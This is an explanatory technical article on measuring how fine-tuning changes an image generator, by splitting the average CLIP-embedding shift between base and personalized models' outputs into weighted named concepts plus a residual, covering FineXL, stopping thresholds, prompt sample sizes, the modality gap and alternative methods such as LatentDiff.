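# Splitting the difference between two image distributions into a few named concepts: residual error, stopping thresholds and the number of concepts

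## What is being split, and why

Fine-tuning means training a finished image generator a little further on a small, chosen set of pictures, so that its output takes on their subject or style. The original generator is the base model, and the result is a personalized model. A popular shortcut is to keep the original weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small file of weight changes that anyone with the base model can download and add to it. These files take little computing power to make, and people share them in large numbers. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Deciphering Personalization*, counted more than 80,000 personalized text-to-image models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, cite a survey of 221,304 model files on a rival site, CivitAI. One way to describe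 what fine-tuning changed is to write the difference between the two models' outputs as a weighted sum of plain-language concepts, such as "vivid" or "abstract", plus whatever the sum fails to capture.

An illustrator who wants a personalized model for a picture book might find forty built on the same base. The uploaders' notes won't help much. *CARLoS* (Sarfaty, Haviv and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapter authors seldom share their training images and write little or nothing about the effect, so users choose by trial and error. The illustrator could generate a batch of images from each model and ask a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, to summarize the change. In Wang and Gao's example, fine-tuning has made a model's images both more vivid and more abstract, and the summary reads "a modern artistic style". That phrase doesn't separate the two changes or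 give their sizes, so a very vivid, slightly abstract model could get the same summary as a slightly vivid, very abstract one. She needs a list of the ways each model's images have changed, with a number for the size of each change. Wang and Gao built their method, FineXL, to produce such a list, and it ranked models by degree of personalization more accurately than the text summaries they compared it with.

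Sharing platforms face a similar question when they moderate uploads. In the CivitAI survey that Qiu and colleagues cite, 15.27% of the files were flagged as targeting real people, and moderators still rely heavily on what uploaders choose to disclose.

### Pictures as points, changes as arrows

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. The main encoder here is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The version Sarfaty and colleagues used produces 512 numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a 512-dimensional embedding space. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

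The shift vector describes how fine-tuning changed a generator's images. To compute it, one generates images from the base and personalized models with the same prompts, encodes them, subtracts the base embedding from the personalized one for each prompt, and averages the differences. Content requested in the prompt, such as a dog or a street, appears in both images and largely cancels, while changes that recur across prompts remain. Sarfaty and colleagues independently arrived at the same quantity as a way to search for adapters by their effect.

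A concept direction is a vector in the same space that represents one named concept. FineXL computes it from text. For the concept "vivid", it takes the embedding of a prompt with that word added and subtracts the embedding of the prompt without it, over many prompts. The set of all candidate directions is called the dictionary.

In a simplified space drawn on a flat page, "vivid" is an arrow one unit long pointing right, and "abstract" is an arrow one unit long pointing up. Fine-tuning has moved the average output 4 units right and 3 units up, so the shift vector has length 5. If the dictionary contains only "vivid", the closest approximation is 4 units right. That 4 is the weight, the number by which the concept direction is multiplied, and the remaining gap of 3 units up is the residual. Adding "abstract" with a weight of 3 reduces the residual to zero. If fine-tuning also introduced motion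 blur, and blur points out of the page, no mixture of the two arrows can reach the tip of the shift vector. The residual is then the height of the tip above the page, and it remains until blur is added to the dictionary.

In 512 dimensions the picture is the same and the formula is short:

**v = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + r**

Here v is the shift vector, each c is a concept direction, each w is its weight, N is the number of concepts and r is the residual. The usual method, least squares, chooses the weights that make r as short as possible. Each weight also depends on the length of its concept direction, so weights are comparable between concepts only when all the directions have the same length.

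### From residual to explained share

The length of the residual is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that changed a lot will leave a longer residual than one that barely changed. Dividing the residual's length by the length of the shift vector gives the relative residual, which runs from 0 (fully explained) to 1 (nothing explained). In the one-word example, it was 3/5, or 0.6.

It is tempting to read 0.6 as "40% explained". The right figure is 64%, and the reason is Pythagoras. Call the weighted sum of concepts the approximation. In a least-squares fit the residual stands at right angles to the approximation, because if it leaned towards any concept in the sum, a small change in that concept's weight would shorten it, and the fit would not have been the best one. The shift vector is therefore the long side of a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are the approximation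 and the residual:

|v|² = |approximation|² + |r|²

Dividing by |v|² gives the fraction of the squared length that the concepts account for:

**explained share = 1 − (relative residual)²**

| Relative residual | Explained share | Angle between shift vector and approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 6° |
| 0.2 | 96% | 12° |
| 0.3 | 91% | 17° |
| 0.4 | 84% | 24° |
| 0.6 | 64% | 37° |

Because the residual error is squared, a given reduction adds more to the share explained when the error is large. Reducing the error from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 20 percentage points, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds three. This relationship holds for least squares but not for methods that deliberately shrink the weights, because their residual is no longer perpendicular to the approximation.

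### The hypothesis underneath

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. The arithmetic above does not guarantee that it holds. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the vector from "man" to "woman", so adding the second vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". FineXL depends on the hypothesis in two ways. The vector for "vivid" has to point the same way whatever the picture shows, and the vector for "vivid and abstract" has to be a weighted sum of the vectors for each word.

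The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept in every network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the hypothesis covers only some concepts, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always drop the concept that failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that it is testable only when the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data are all specified. They also list dozens of papers whose methods rely on the hypothesis, a use they consider weak when nobody has tested it. For FineXL, the model is CLIP, the place is its final embedding, the features are the concept words, and the data are the prompts in use and the images made from them.

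Wang and Gao tested how closely two single-word vectors add up to the vector for a joint description such as "vibrant and abstract". They found the weighted sum closest to the joint vector and measured the cosine between the two. CLIP scored 0.79 and ALIGN, the best of the four encoders, scored 0.81. The fit is weaker than it looks from these figures, because the explained share in a least-squares fit is the square of the cosine. CLIP's 0.79 therefore corresponds to about 62% explained and a relative residual of about 0.6, even though the two words were known in advance.

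Work on images gives similar evidence. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested whether ten changes, such as clean to dirty or foggy to sunny, have consistent directions in 46 vision encoders. Within one kind of picture, such as kitchens, the direction was consistent beyond chance in 99.1% of tests. Across kinds, such as from kitchens to carpets, this fell to 52.2%. The cross-kind results varied widely by concept, from 85.5% for foggy to sunny to 18.3% for dry to wet. CLIP did better than most encoders, and eleven of its twelve cross-kind comparisons for clean to dirty beat chance. But the directions in those eleven were only weakly similar, with cosines between 0.09 and 0.25, compared with 0.35 to 0.62 within a kind. A concept direction averaged over portraits, landscapes and machines may therefore fit none of them closely, which is a reason to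 build it from prompts like the ones the illustrator will use.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured something close to explained share. They wrote each image's embedding as a sum of one vector per concept (shape, colour, position and so on) and computed what fraction of the variation the sums captured, using the same formula, one minus squared residual over squared total. The fraction was 0.4 to 0.6 for CLIP, its relative SigLIP and the image-only encoder DINO, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They also found that the directions of different concepts were close to perpendicular, as in the paper-sheet picture, with average cosines of about 0.1. These figures are for single images. A shift vector averages over many images, so it may well split more cleanly.

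The hypothesis is therefore only a fair approximation for CLIP. The residual contains both deviations from additivity and any concepts missing from the list, and we cannot distinguish the two from its length.

### FineXL in outline

FineXL involves no training. It gives the base model and the personalized model the same prompts. For each pair of images, it records the difference between their CLIP embeddings and uses a vision-language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) to describe how the images differ in single adjectives or short phrases. The average of the embedding differences is the shift vector, and the pooled phrases are the candidate concepts. CLIP's text encoder turns each candidate into a concept direction. FineXL goes through the candidates one at a time and adds up the cosines between each candidate's direction and those of the concepts already kept. If the total is above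 a set limit, it discards the candidate as a near-synonym, such as "vibrant" when "vivid" is already on the list. Otherwise it adds the concept to the list, refits all the weights and checks the residual. It stops when the residual falls below the residual threshold, which is a set fraction of the shift vector's length, and returns the concepts with their weights.

### A description in CLIP's space, not the generator's

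Diffusion models, the most common image generators, typically start from random noise in a compressed "latent" space, remove the noise step by step, and decode the result into a picture. FineXL passes the finished pictures to CLIP's image encoder and does all its geometry on the encoder's outputs, without using the generator's internal space.

The main benefit of this procedure is that it can compare generators with entirely different internals on one scale, because it doesn't require access to their weights. Wang and Gao applied the same procedure to diffusion models, a generative adversarial network and a model that produces images token by token.

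However, this approach captures only changes that CLIP encodes. Sarfaty and colleagues note that CLIP is weak on spatial composition and fine-grained texture. If fine-tuning mainly altered brushwork or the placement of figures, the shift vector may be short or point in a misleading direction. A small residual would then mean only that the concepts describe the shift in CLIP embeddings well.

The weights are also not proportional to the strength setting used on the generator. Wang and Gao used a latent-space editing technique to add a mustache to portraits at increasing strengths, and compared the strength with FineXL's weight for "mustache". The weight rose from 0.34 to 0.83 between strengths 3 and 5, but only to 0.90 by strength 9. They attributed this uneven rise to the difference between the latent space and the space in which FineXL computes its weights. Sarfaty and colleagues found a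 similar pattern when they increased the scale setting of ten adapters. The size of the effect in CLIP generally grew, but at different rates, and for some adapters it levelled off or dipped. A weight of 0.8 therefore does not mean twice as much fine-tuning as 0.4, though the weights can still be used to rank models.

Some researchers instead read the adapter's weights, without generating any images. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a network to predict from an adapter's weights which attributes its training images had. It reached a micro-averaged F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) of 75% on adapters made from celebrity faces and 43% on adapters made from bird photographs. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) reports that weights matched adapters of the same artistic style about as well as image-based methods did, and slightly better in the harder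 cases. Reading weights avoids CLIP's weaknesses and the need to generate images, which took Sarfaty and colleagues about seven GPU-hours per adapter. But Han and colleagues needed a labelled collection of adapters, with all the image adapters built on one base model, and the labels fixed the vocabulary in advance. The outside encoder seems the better choice for an illustrator with open-ended questions about what the pictures look like.

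A moderator may want to know both everything that fine-tuning changed and which change was intended. Fine-tuning often alters things its author never meant to change, and Qiu and colleagues point out that a list of all the changes does not show which one was the aim. Their method uses the adapter's weights to shortlist the prompts most likely to expose that aim, and generates images only for those prompts.

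### Few words or a small residual

The illustrator wants a short list that accounts for most of what changed, but these two goals conflict. Adding a concept to a least-squares fit either shortens the residual or leaves it the same, so a stricter threshold never requires fewer concepts from the same ordered list and usually requires more. With enough concepts the exercise becomes pointless, because any 512 independent directions can reproduce any vector in a 512-dimensional space, whatever words are attached to them. A loose threshold gives a list that a person can read, but it may leave out a large part of the shift, possibly including the change that would have put her off the model. In Wang and Gao's trial, a threshold of 0.1 required 68 concepts and a threshold of 0.6 required five.

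## Measuring the shift between two sets of outputs

A residual threshold of 0.2 means little unless the shift vector itself is accurate to within about a fifth of its length. The illustrator controls that accuracy through her choice of prompts and the number of images she generates. With one pair of images for each of n prompts, the shift vector is

**v = (1/n) × Σ [E(personalized image for prompt i) − E(base image for prompt i)]**

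Here E is the encoder. Wang and Gao used captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, for the scenes in their synthetic test images. A typical caption describes a helmeted man riding a moped along an unpaved road. The average describes how two models differ on the prompts used to compute it, and that difference may not hold for other subjects. For a picture book, prompts about foxes, kitchens and rainy villages would be more useful.

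### The same prompts and the same noise

In the flat-page example, suppose the base model's picture of a dog sits at (10, 0) and its picture of a street at (0, 10), and fine-tuning moves every picture 4 units right and 3 up. If both models draw both subjects, the difference for each subject is (4, 3), and so is the average. If the base model draws only the dog and the personalized model only the street, the difference is (−6, 13), which mostly reflects the change of subject from dog to street. The subjects would also balance out with enough randomly chosen prompts for each model, but that takes many more images.

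Giving both models the same prompts reduces the variance of the measured difference between their outputs, which is the usual statistical argument for paired comparisons. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and a shared prompt makes the covariance large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for language-model tests for this reason, and because it requires nothing extra and leaves the expected difference unchanged. Pairing helps more when the paired results are more alike. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that, for image classifiers, pairing reduced the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% when the images had digital corruptions, but by less than 10% in the most extreme conditions. Pairing should therefore help least with a personalized model whose pictures hardly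 resemble the base model's.

Both models also need the same random noise, because different noise gives a different dog. Wang and Gao's formula for the shift uses the same noise for both models. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that seven diffusion models trained on one dataset produced similar images from the same noise, even with different training procedures. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) compared two models trained on different face photographs, using samplers that add fresh noise at every step as well as at the start. The average cosine similarity between the models' images was 0.91 when they shared the sequence of added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. Sharing the starting noise made little difference.

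Those were small models without text prompts. Still, a base model and its fine-tuned version have far more in common than two models trained separately, so matching the noise should work at least as well for them. To match it, the illustrator should fix the random seed and the sampler settings, and check that the software reuses the whole noise sequence, not only its first step. Some samplers add no noise after the start, so with those she only has to match the starting noise.

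### Sums and averages

Wang and Gao's formula for estimating the shift adds up the differences without dividing by n, although their step-by-step algorithm does divide. Summing keeps the direction of the vector but makes it n times as long. The residual grows by the same factor, so the relative residual stays the same, but an absolute threshold becomes much stricter. If the average shift has length 0.5, a fixed threshold of 0.1 allows a relative residual of 0.2. Summed over 100 prompts, the same shift has length 50, and the same threshold allows a relative residual of only 0.002, which no list of words is likely to reach. FineXL avoids this problem by using a relative threshold.

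The printed algorithm also divides the shift by the number of prompts, n, but leaves the concept directions as sums. Following it literally makes every weight n times too small, so a run with 50 prompts would give weights twice as large as a run with 100. Averaging the shift and rescaling every concept direction to length 1 solves both problems.

### How many prompts are enough

Wang and Gao estimated the shift from samples of 10 to 500 prompts and compared each estimate with one from a much larger sample. They compared the two vectors by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They used two sets of training images: Style Transfer, which contains photographs rendered in 50 styles, and WikiArt, a collection of paintings.

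Cosine distance makes the errors look smaller than they are. Suppose the dictionary held one concept that pointed exactly along the true shift. If the measured vector were at cosine distance δ from the true shift, the cosine of the angle between them would be 1 − δ, and fitting the concept would leave a relative residual equal to the sine of that angle, √(1 − (1 − δ)²). The table converts Wang and Gao's distances into relative residuals, the same unit as the threshold.

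| Prompts | Style Transfer: cosine distance | Style Transfer: relative residual | WikiArt: cosine distance | WikiArt: relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.13 |

Wang and Gao recommend 25 to 50 prompts for Style Transfer and 100 to 200 for WikiArt. In both cases sampling alone then leaves a relative residual of 0.20 to 0.24, and FineXL's default threshold is 0.2. So at the recommended sample sizes, the threshold lies at or below the sampling noise. A complete and correct list of concepts could fail the test, and FineXL would go on adding words until some of them happened to fit the random error. (The noise level can itself serve as a stopping point.)

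There are two reasons for caution about the exact figures. Wang and Gao chose the default of 0.2 on their synthetic images, where the noise may be lower, but they give no sample-size results for those images. They also don't give the size of the large reference sample. If that sample included the smaller ones, the two estimates share some of their error, and the true distances are larger than the table shows, especially at 500 prompts.

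The errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, n, as they do for most averages. As a fraction of the true shift's length, the sideways error is about 2.9/√n for WikiArt and 1.2/√n for Style Transfer. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 840 prompts for WikiArt and about 150 for Style Transfer. The numerator is the scatter of the individual differences divided by the length of the shift. If a second model's shift is half as long and its images scatter just as much, the numerator doubles, and the illustrator needs four times as many prompts for the same relative accuracy. The lightly fine-tuned models on her list therefore take the most prompts to describe well.

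Braun (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied vectors computed as the average difference between a model's internal activations on paired examples of opposite behaviour. For most of the 36 behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, which Braun considered stable. That is enough for steering a model, but a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a relative residual of 0.31. The vectors needed fewer pairs to stabilise for behaviours where the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

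Small samples also make the measured shift too long. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random error is nearly perpendicular to the true shift, so their lengths combine like the two legs of a right triangle. With 10 WikiArt prompts, the error is about as long as the true shift, which makes the measured shift about 1.4 times its true length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same tendency in language models, where the raw differences shrank as the number of examples grew. Comparisons of shift size between two personalized models should therefore use the same number of prompts for each, though the error will still inflate a small shift more than a large one.

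The illustrator can estimate her error without a huge reference sample. She splits her prompts at random into two halves, computes a shift vector from each, and takes the cosine c between them. If the errors in the two halves are independent and roughly perpendicular to the shift, sampling error leaves a relative residual of about √((1 − c)/(1 + c)) in the full estimate. A cosine of 0.9 gives a residual of about 0.23, which is too large for a threshold of 0.2, while a cosine of 0.98 gives 0.10.

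If the error is too large, she can add prompts or generate several images for each one. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from the choice of test questions and noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons of language models, the noise in the answers was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question greatly reduced the error. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing cut the standard error from 6% to 4%, and averaging as well cut it to between 1% and 2%. But for a fixed number of images, new prompts are at least as good as repeats, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats make sense when suitable prompts are scarce. They are also the right choice if she cares only about the 30 scenes in her book, because the choice of prompts then contributes no error.

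### What an average hides

Averaging the differences across prompts removes changes that cancel out, and adding more prompts won't recover them. Suppose fine-tuning makes every picture 3 units more abstract, makes portraits 4 units more vivid and makes landscapes 4 units less vivid. Written as (vividness, abstractness), the differences are (4, 3) for portraits and (−4, 3) for landscapes, so with equal numbers of each the average is (0, 3). The concept "abstract" explains this average with zero residual. Yet each picture moved 5 units, and the average accounts for only 9/25, or 36%, of the squared change. A report that the pictures only became more abstract would mislead an illustrator whose book has both portraits and landscapes.

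One warning sign is an average that is much shorter than the individual differences. Braun used this ratio and found that it was lowest for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. Random scatter also lowers the ratio. The WikiArt figures above imply that a typical single difference is about three times as long as the average even if no changes cancel. To tell scatter from cancelling changes, the illustrator can compute separate shifts for portraits and landscapes and check whether they differ by more than their sampling errors. Transport maps do this more systematically by moving each subgroup of images by its own shift.

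Averaging shrinks a change that appears in only a minority of images, though it doesn't cancel it. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between generators that appear only with certain prompts. Their method, CompCon, gives both models the same prompts and has a vision-language model list what appears in one set of images and not the other. It then searches for a description of the prompts that trigger the difference. They found that PixArt added flames to images for prompts about strong emotions and wet streets to images for prompts about loneliness, while SDXL-Lightning did not. These models were trained separately, but fine-tuning a single model could easily cause similar prompt-dependent changes.

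If flames appear in 4% of the images and shift each of those by 5 units, they shift the average by 0.2 units. If a general change of style also shifts the average by 5 units, omitting "flames" from the list of concepts leaves a relative residual of 0.04, far below any threshold that Wang and Gao found usable. A change as strong as the style change has to affect roughly a fifth of the images before omitting it raises the residual above 0.2.

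The average also doesn't capture changes in variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost when they trained it to produce images that a scoring network rated highly. With a standard training method, diversity in CLIP's space fell from 0.268 to 0.111, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set, fell from 79.0 to 36.9. The shift vector would describe any change in such a model's average look, but not this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues trained for a reward rather than an artist's style, so the loss may be smaller in the illustrator's case. She can check by computing the average distance of each model's embeddings from their mean.

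More generally, two distributions can differ even when their means are the same. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, draw three distributions with clearly different shapes but the same mean and the same variance along each axis. A shift vector of zero therefore doesn't prove that two models behave alike. One remedy is to turn each embedding into a much longer list of features before averaging. If the features come from a characteristic kernel, the two averages are equal only when the distributions are identical (*The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). The length of the difference between the averages is then a sound test of whether anything changed. But these features don't come with words attached, so the test can't produce a list of concepts.

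### Comparing distributions one feature at a time

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) also describes the shift in words, but it compares whole distributions, not just averages. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each CLIP embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as surfboards or stripes. LatentDiff labels each feature with the nearest of 20,000 common English words. For each feature, it makes one histogram of the feature's strength per image set, then ranks the features by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two histograms. This divergence is zero when the histograms are identical and largest when they don't overlap.

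In the example of portraits and landscapes, suppose every base image scored 4 on a "vivid" feature, and after fine-tuning the portraits score 8 and the landscapes 0. The mean is still 4, but the histograms no longer overlap, so the feature goes to the top of the ranking. LatentDiff would flag vividness as changed but could not determine which set has more of it, because it uses the sign of the difference in means, which is zero here.

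A second branch of LatentDiff looks for differences that the features don't cover. It trains a small classifier on the image embeddings to tell the two sets apart and picks out the ten images most typical of each set. A captioning model describes those images, and a language model summarizes how the captions differ between the sets. Because the classifier uses whole embeddings, it can also detect changes in how features combine, which separate histograms miss.

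Flora and colleagues tested LatentDiff on pairs of image sets that differ in only a small part. For example, both sets might show dogs, with some surfboards in one and some motorcycles in the other. The distinguishing images made up about 5% to 50% of a set. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the correct label, with 1 for a perfect match. LatentDiff's histogram branch averaged 0.548 alone, and both branches together averaged 0.678. VisDiff, an earlier method that captions a random sample of images from each set, averaged 0.298. VisDiff took 5.4 hours on these tests, and the histogram branch took 0.96 hours. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the differences became rarer, while LatentDiff's scores showed no such trend. In a test on more than a million images, with distinguishing groups as small as 1% of a set, LatentDiff's score fell to 0.41. Some of its answers in that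 test were only loosely right, such as "armor" for a group of protective coverings.

LatentDiff works better than the shift vector when the change affects a small share of the images, when it goes in opposite directions for different subjects, or when the two sets don't come from the same prompts, as with a platform that has only two folders of finished pictures. It suits the illustrator's main question less well. Its divergence scores are not weights and don't add up to a total, so there is no residual showing how much of the change the list missed. The tests also used sets that were alike except for one kind of object. A personalized model that restyles every picture would change many features at once, which could push a rare feature far down the ranking. Flora and colleagues report a few successes with style, such as finding "gothic" when they compared gothic with modernist buildings,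 but describe style and composition as an open challenge. For a change of style that affects nearly every image, the shift vector is still more useful, provided the sample is large enough.

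## Building the list of candidate concepts

Once the illustrator has an accurate shift vector, she needs a dictionary of concept directions to explain it. A change that matches no concept in the dictionary stays in the residual or distorts the weights of other concepts. Candidates can come from a vision-language model given the images, from a fixed list of words, or from an algorithm that finds recurring directions in the data, which are named later.

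### Asking a vision-language model

FineXL takes its candidate concepts from a vision-language model's descriptions of changes between pairs of real images, so each candidate already has a name. The prompt's exact wording seems to matter little. The error in ranking ten levels of personalization stayed at 0.7 ranks when Wang and Gao shortened or expanded the prompt.

They also tested whether three such models propose the right words. Their synthetic images come in 15 styles, each with a known description. For each style, they gave the proposed words to a language model, which had to pick the true description from 5, 10 or 15 options.

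| Model proposing the words | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 15 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With 15 styles, each miss lowers the score by 6.7 points, so GPT-4o missed one style in the hardest test and Llama missed five. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. But the test is easier than it looks, because words like "flat colours" and "bold outlines" could lead the judge to "cartoon" even if the model never proposed it, and the test did not penalise wrong words proposed alongside the right ones.

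Pooling the answers also helps find rare changes. If fine-tuning adds flames to 4% of the images, the flames barely change the average, but 100 pairs have a 98% chance of including at least one with flames. With 25 pairs, the chance is 64%. Pooling also keeps every mistaken remark, so the illustrator should record how many pairs each word came from. A word from only one pair in a hundred reflects either a rare change or an error, and she can look at that pair to find out which.

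### Using a fixed vocabulary

FineXL builds a separate word list for each personalized model, which makes the forty models on the illustrator's list harder to compare. One word list might contain "vivid" and another "colourful". Even a word that appears on both can get a different weight on each, because its weight depends on the other words in the list.

A fixed vocabulary gives every model the same candidates. LatentDiff uses 20,000 common English words, and a method called SpLiCE uses a fixed vocabulary to describe single images. Such a list also covers changes that a vision-language model might overlook, as long as there is a word for them.

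The drawback of a long list is that more words fit by accident. In 512 dimensions, the best of 50 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.10 with any given vector, and the best of 20,000 has a cosine of about 0.18. An irrelevant word from the long list could therefore explain about 3% of the remaining difference, compared with 1% for the short list. A long list also contains many near-synonyms, and it doesn't indicate that "surfboard" is an unlikely description of a painting style.

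A good compromise is to collect proposals from a vision-language model for all forty models, merge the obvious duplicates, and use the merged list for every model. The illustrator can also add terms that matter for her book, such as "watercolour" or "frightening".

### Turning a word into a direction

FineXL turns a word into a direction by measuring how adding it to the prompts changes their text embeddings. With averaging in place of Wang and Gao's sum, the formula is

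**c = (1/n) × Σ [T(prompt i with the word) − T(prompt i)]**

Here T is CLIP's text encoder, and the illustrator rescales the result to length 1.

Encoding the word "vivid" by itself would work badly, though it would be simpler, because models of CLIP's type have a "modality gap". Their image and text embeddings tend to occupy distinct regions of the shared space, as *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes. *Cross the Gap* (2025) measured the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding on COCO and found 0.82 for two versions of CLIP, which is large for vectors of length 1. The number of dimensions isn't the cause, since the distance stayed between 0.34 and 0.35 when *Mind the Gap* (2022) trained CLIP-style models with 64 to 512 dimensions.

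In the flat-page picture, all the images lie on one sheet of paper, and all the texts lie on a second sheet some distance above it. An arrow from the origin to the text "vivid" depends mostly on the height of the second sheet, as does the arrow to "blurry", so the two would look alike. An arrow between two texts stays within the upper sheet, and an arrow between two images stays within the lower one. If the sheets are parallel and have the same layout, the height cancels and corresponding text and image arrows match.

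In *DeltaSpace*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in image editing. They trained a network to edit faces using only images, then gave it text instructions. When they used whole image embeddings for training and whole text embeddings for the instructions, the network turned every face into much the same average face. The edits worked when they trained it on differences between image embeddings and gave it differences between text embeddings, such as "face with smile" minus "face". In their two-dimensional plots, the original image and text embeddings formed separate groups, while the differences were better aligned.

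The embedding of a phrase that describes a difference cannot replace the difference between two embeddings. Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, gave CLIP two images and a phrase describing a difference in, for example, size or colour. They tested whether the phrase's embedding pointed towards the image that fitted the phrase and away from the other. CLIP was right 52% to 55% of the time on four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. One likely reason is that the phrase's embedding still contains the offset between text and image embeddings. Fine-tuning CLIP on about 560,000 written comparisons raised the scores only to between 59% and 68%.

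Closing the gap does not reliably help either. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that bringing the two averages together can change which label scores highest for an image, and so make classification worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the effect of the gap and its remedy both vary by task. In FineXL, subtraction removes the constant part of the gap without changing the encoder.

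### How well text directions match image changes

Subtraction would solve the problem completely if each concept had the same direction in the image embeddings as in the text embeddings. Wang and Gao tested how closely the directions match by generating images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, with and without a concept word in the prompt. They averaged the differences between the image embeddings and measured the cosine between that average and the word's text direction. The table gives this cosine, called "alignment", for four encoders. Linearity is the cosine from the earlier test of whether two words' vectors add up to the vector for both. Orthogonality is the cosine between different concepts, and lower is better. The last column is calculated from the alignment.

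| Encoder | Linearity | Orthogonality | Alignment | Relative residual with one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| ALIGN | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Suppose fine-tuning only made pictures more vivid, in exactly the way Stable Diffusion 3.5 does when the prompt asks for it. "Vivid" would then fully explain the change. But at a cosine of 0.72 between the text direction and the image change, the best possible weight leaves a relative residual of √(1 − 0.72²) = 0.69 and explains only 52% of the squared shift. With a threshold of 0.2, FineXL would keep adding words that only correct this mismatch. The illustrator would see those words and their weights on her list as if they were further changes to the pictures.

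The measured alignment depends on the image generator as well as the encoder. CLIP's alignment fell to 0.52 when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was used in place of 3.5, and to 0.34 with version 1.4. Wang and Gao conclude that older generators follow prompts less faithfully, and that a perfect generator would give a figure above 0.72. Their explanation is plausible, but a newer generator could also raise the figure by producing exaggerated, stereotypical versions of each style. Editing photographs directly would settle this for simple concepts such as "vivid" or "blurred". One can increase the saturation or blur by a known amount, then compare the change in the image embedding with the text direction.

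There is also reason to expect worse results on real personalized models than on the synthetic images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated those images too, from prompts that included a style description, so the text directions should fit the synthetic styles unusually well.

The illustrator can avoid much of the mismatch by building concept directions from images. For each word on a shortlist, she uses a generator that follows prompts well to make pictures from prompts with and without the word, then averages the differences between their image embeddings. This takes far more computing than encoding text, so it makes sense for twenty words but not for 20,000. Each direction also has its own sampling error.

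### Learning directions from differences

Some changes are hard to name, and a vision-language model's descriptions may omit them. A sparse autoencoder can find directions in embedding space without a vocabulary. LatentDiff trains one on whole embeddings, but training on the differences between paired embeddings leaves fewer concepts to separate, because subtraction removes whatever the two images share.

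Sparse autoencoders don't generally come with a guarantee that each learned direction corresponds to one real concept. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove such a guarantee for autoencoders trained on differences. In their set-up, each pair of texts differs in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. The autoencoder must reconstruct each difference using as few directions as possible on average. It then recovers the true concept directions, apart from their order and scale, if three main conditions hold:

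- Concepts are linear in the embedding space.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others.

The last condition is a problem when studying only one personalized model. If fine-tuning made every picture both more vivid and more abstract, no pair shows one change without the other. The autoencoder could then represent both changes with a single direction, which is sparser than correctly using two. Pooling the differences from all forty models would help, because some models will make pictures more vivid without making them more abstract. With a hundred prompts, pooling also increases the number of differences from 100 to 4,000.

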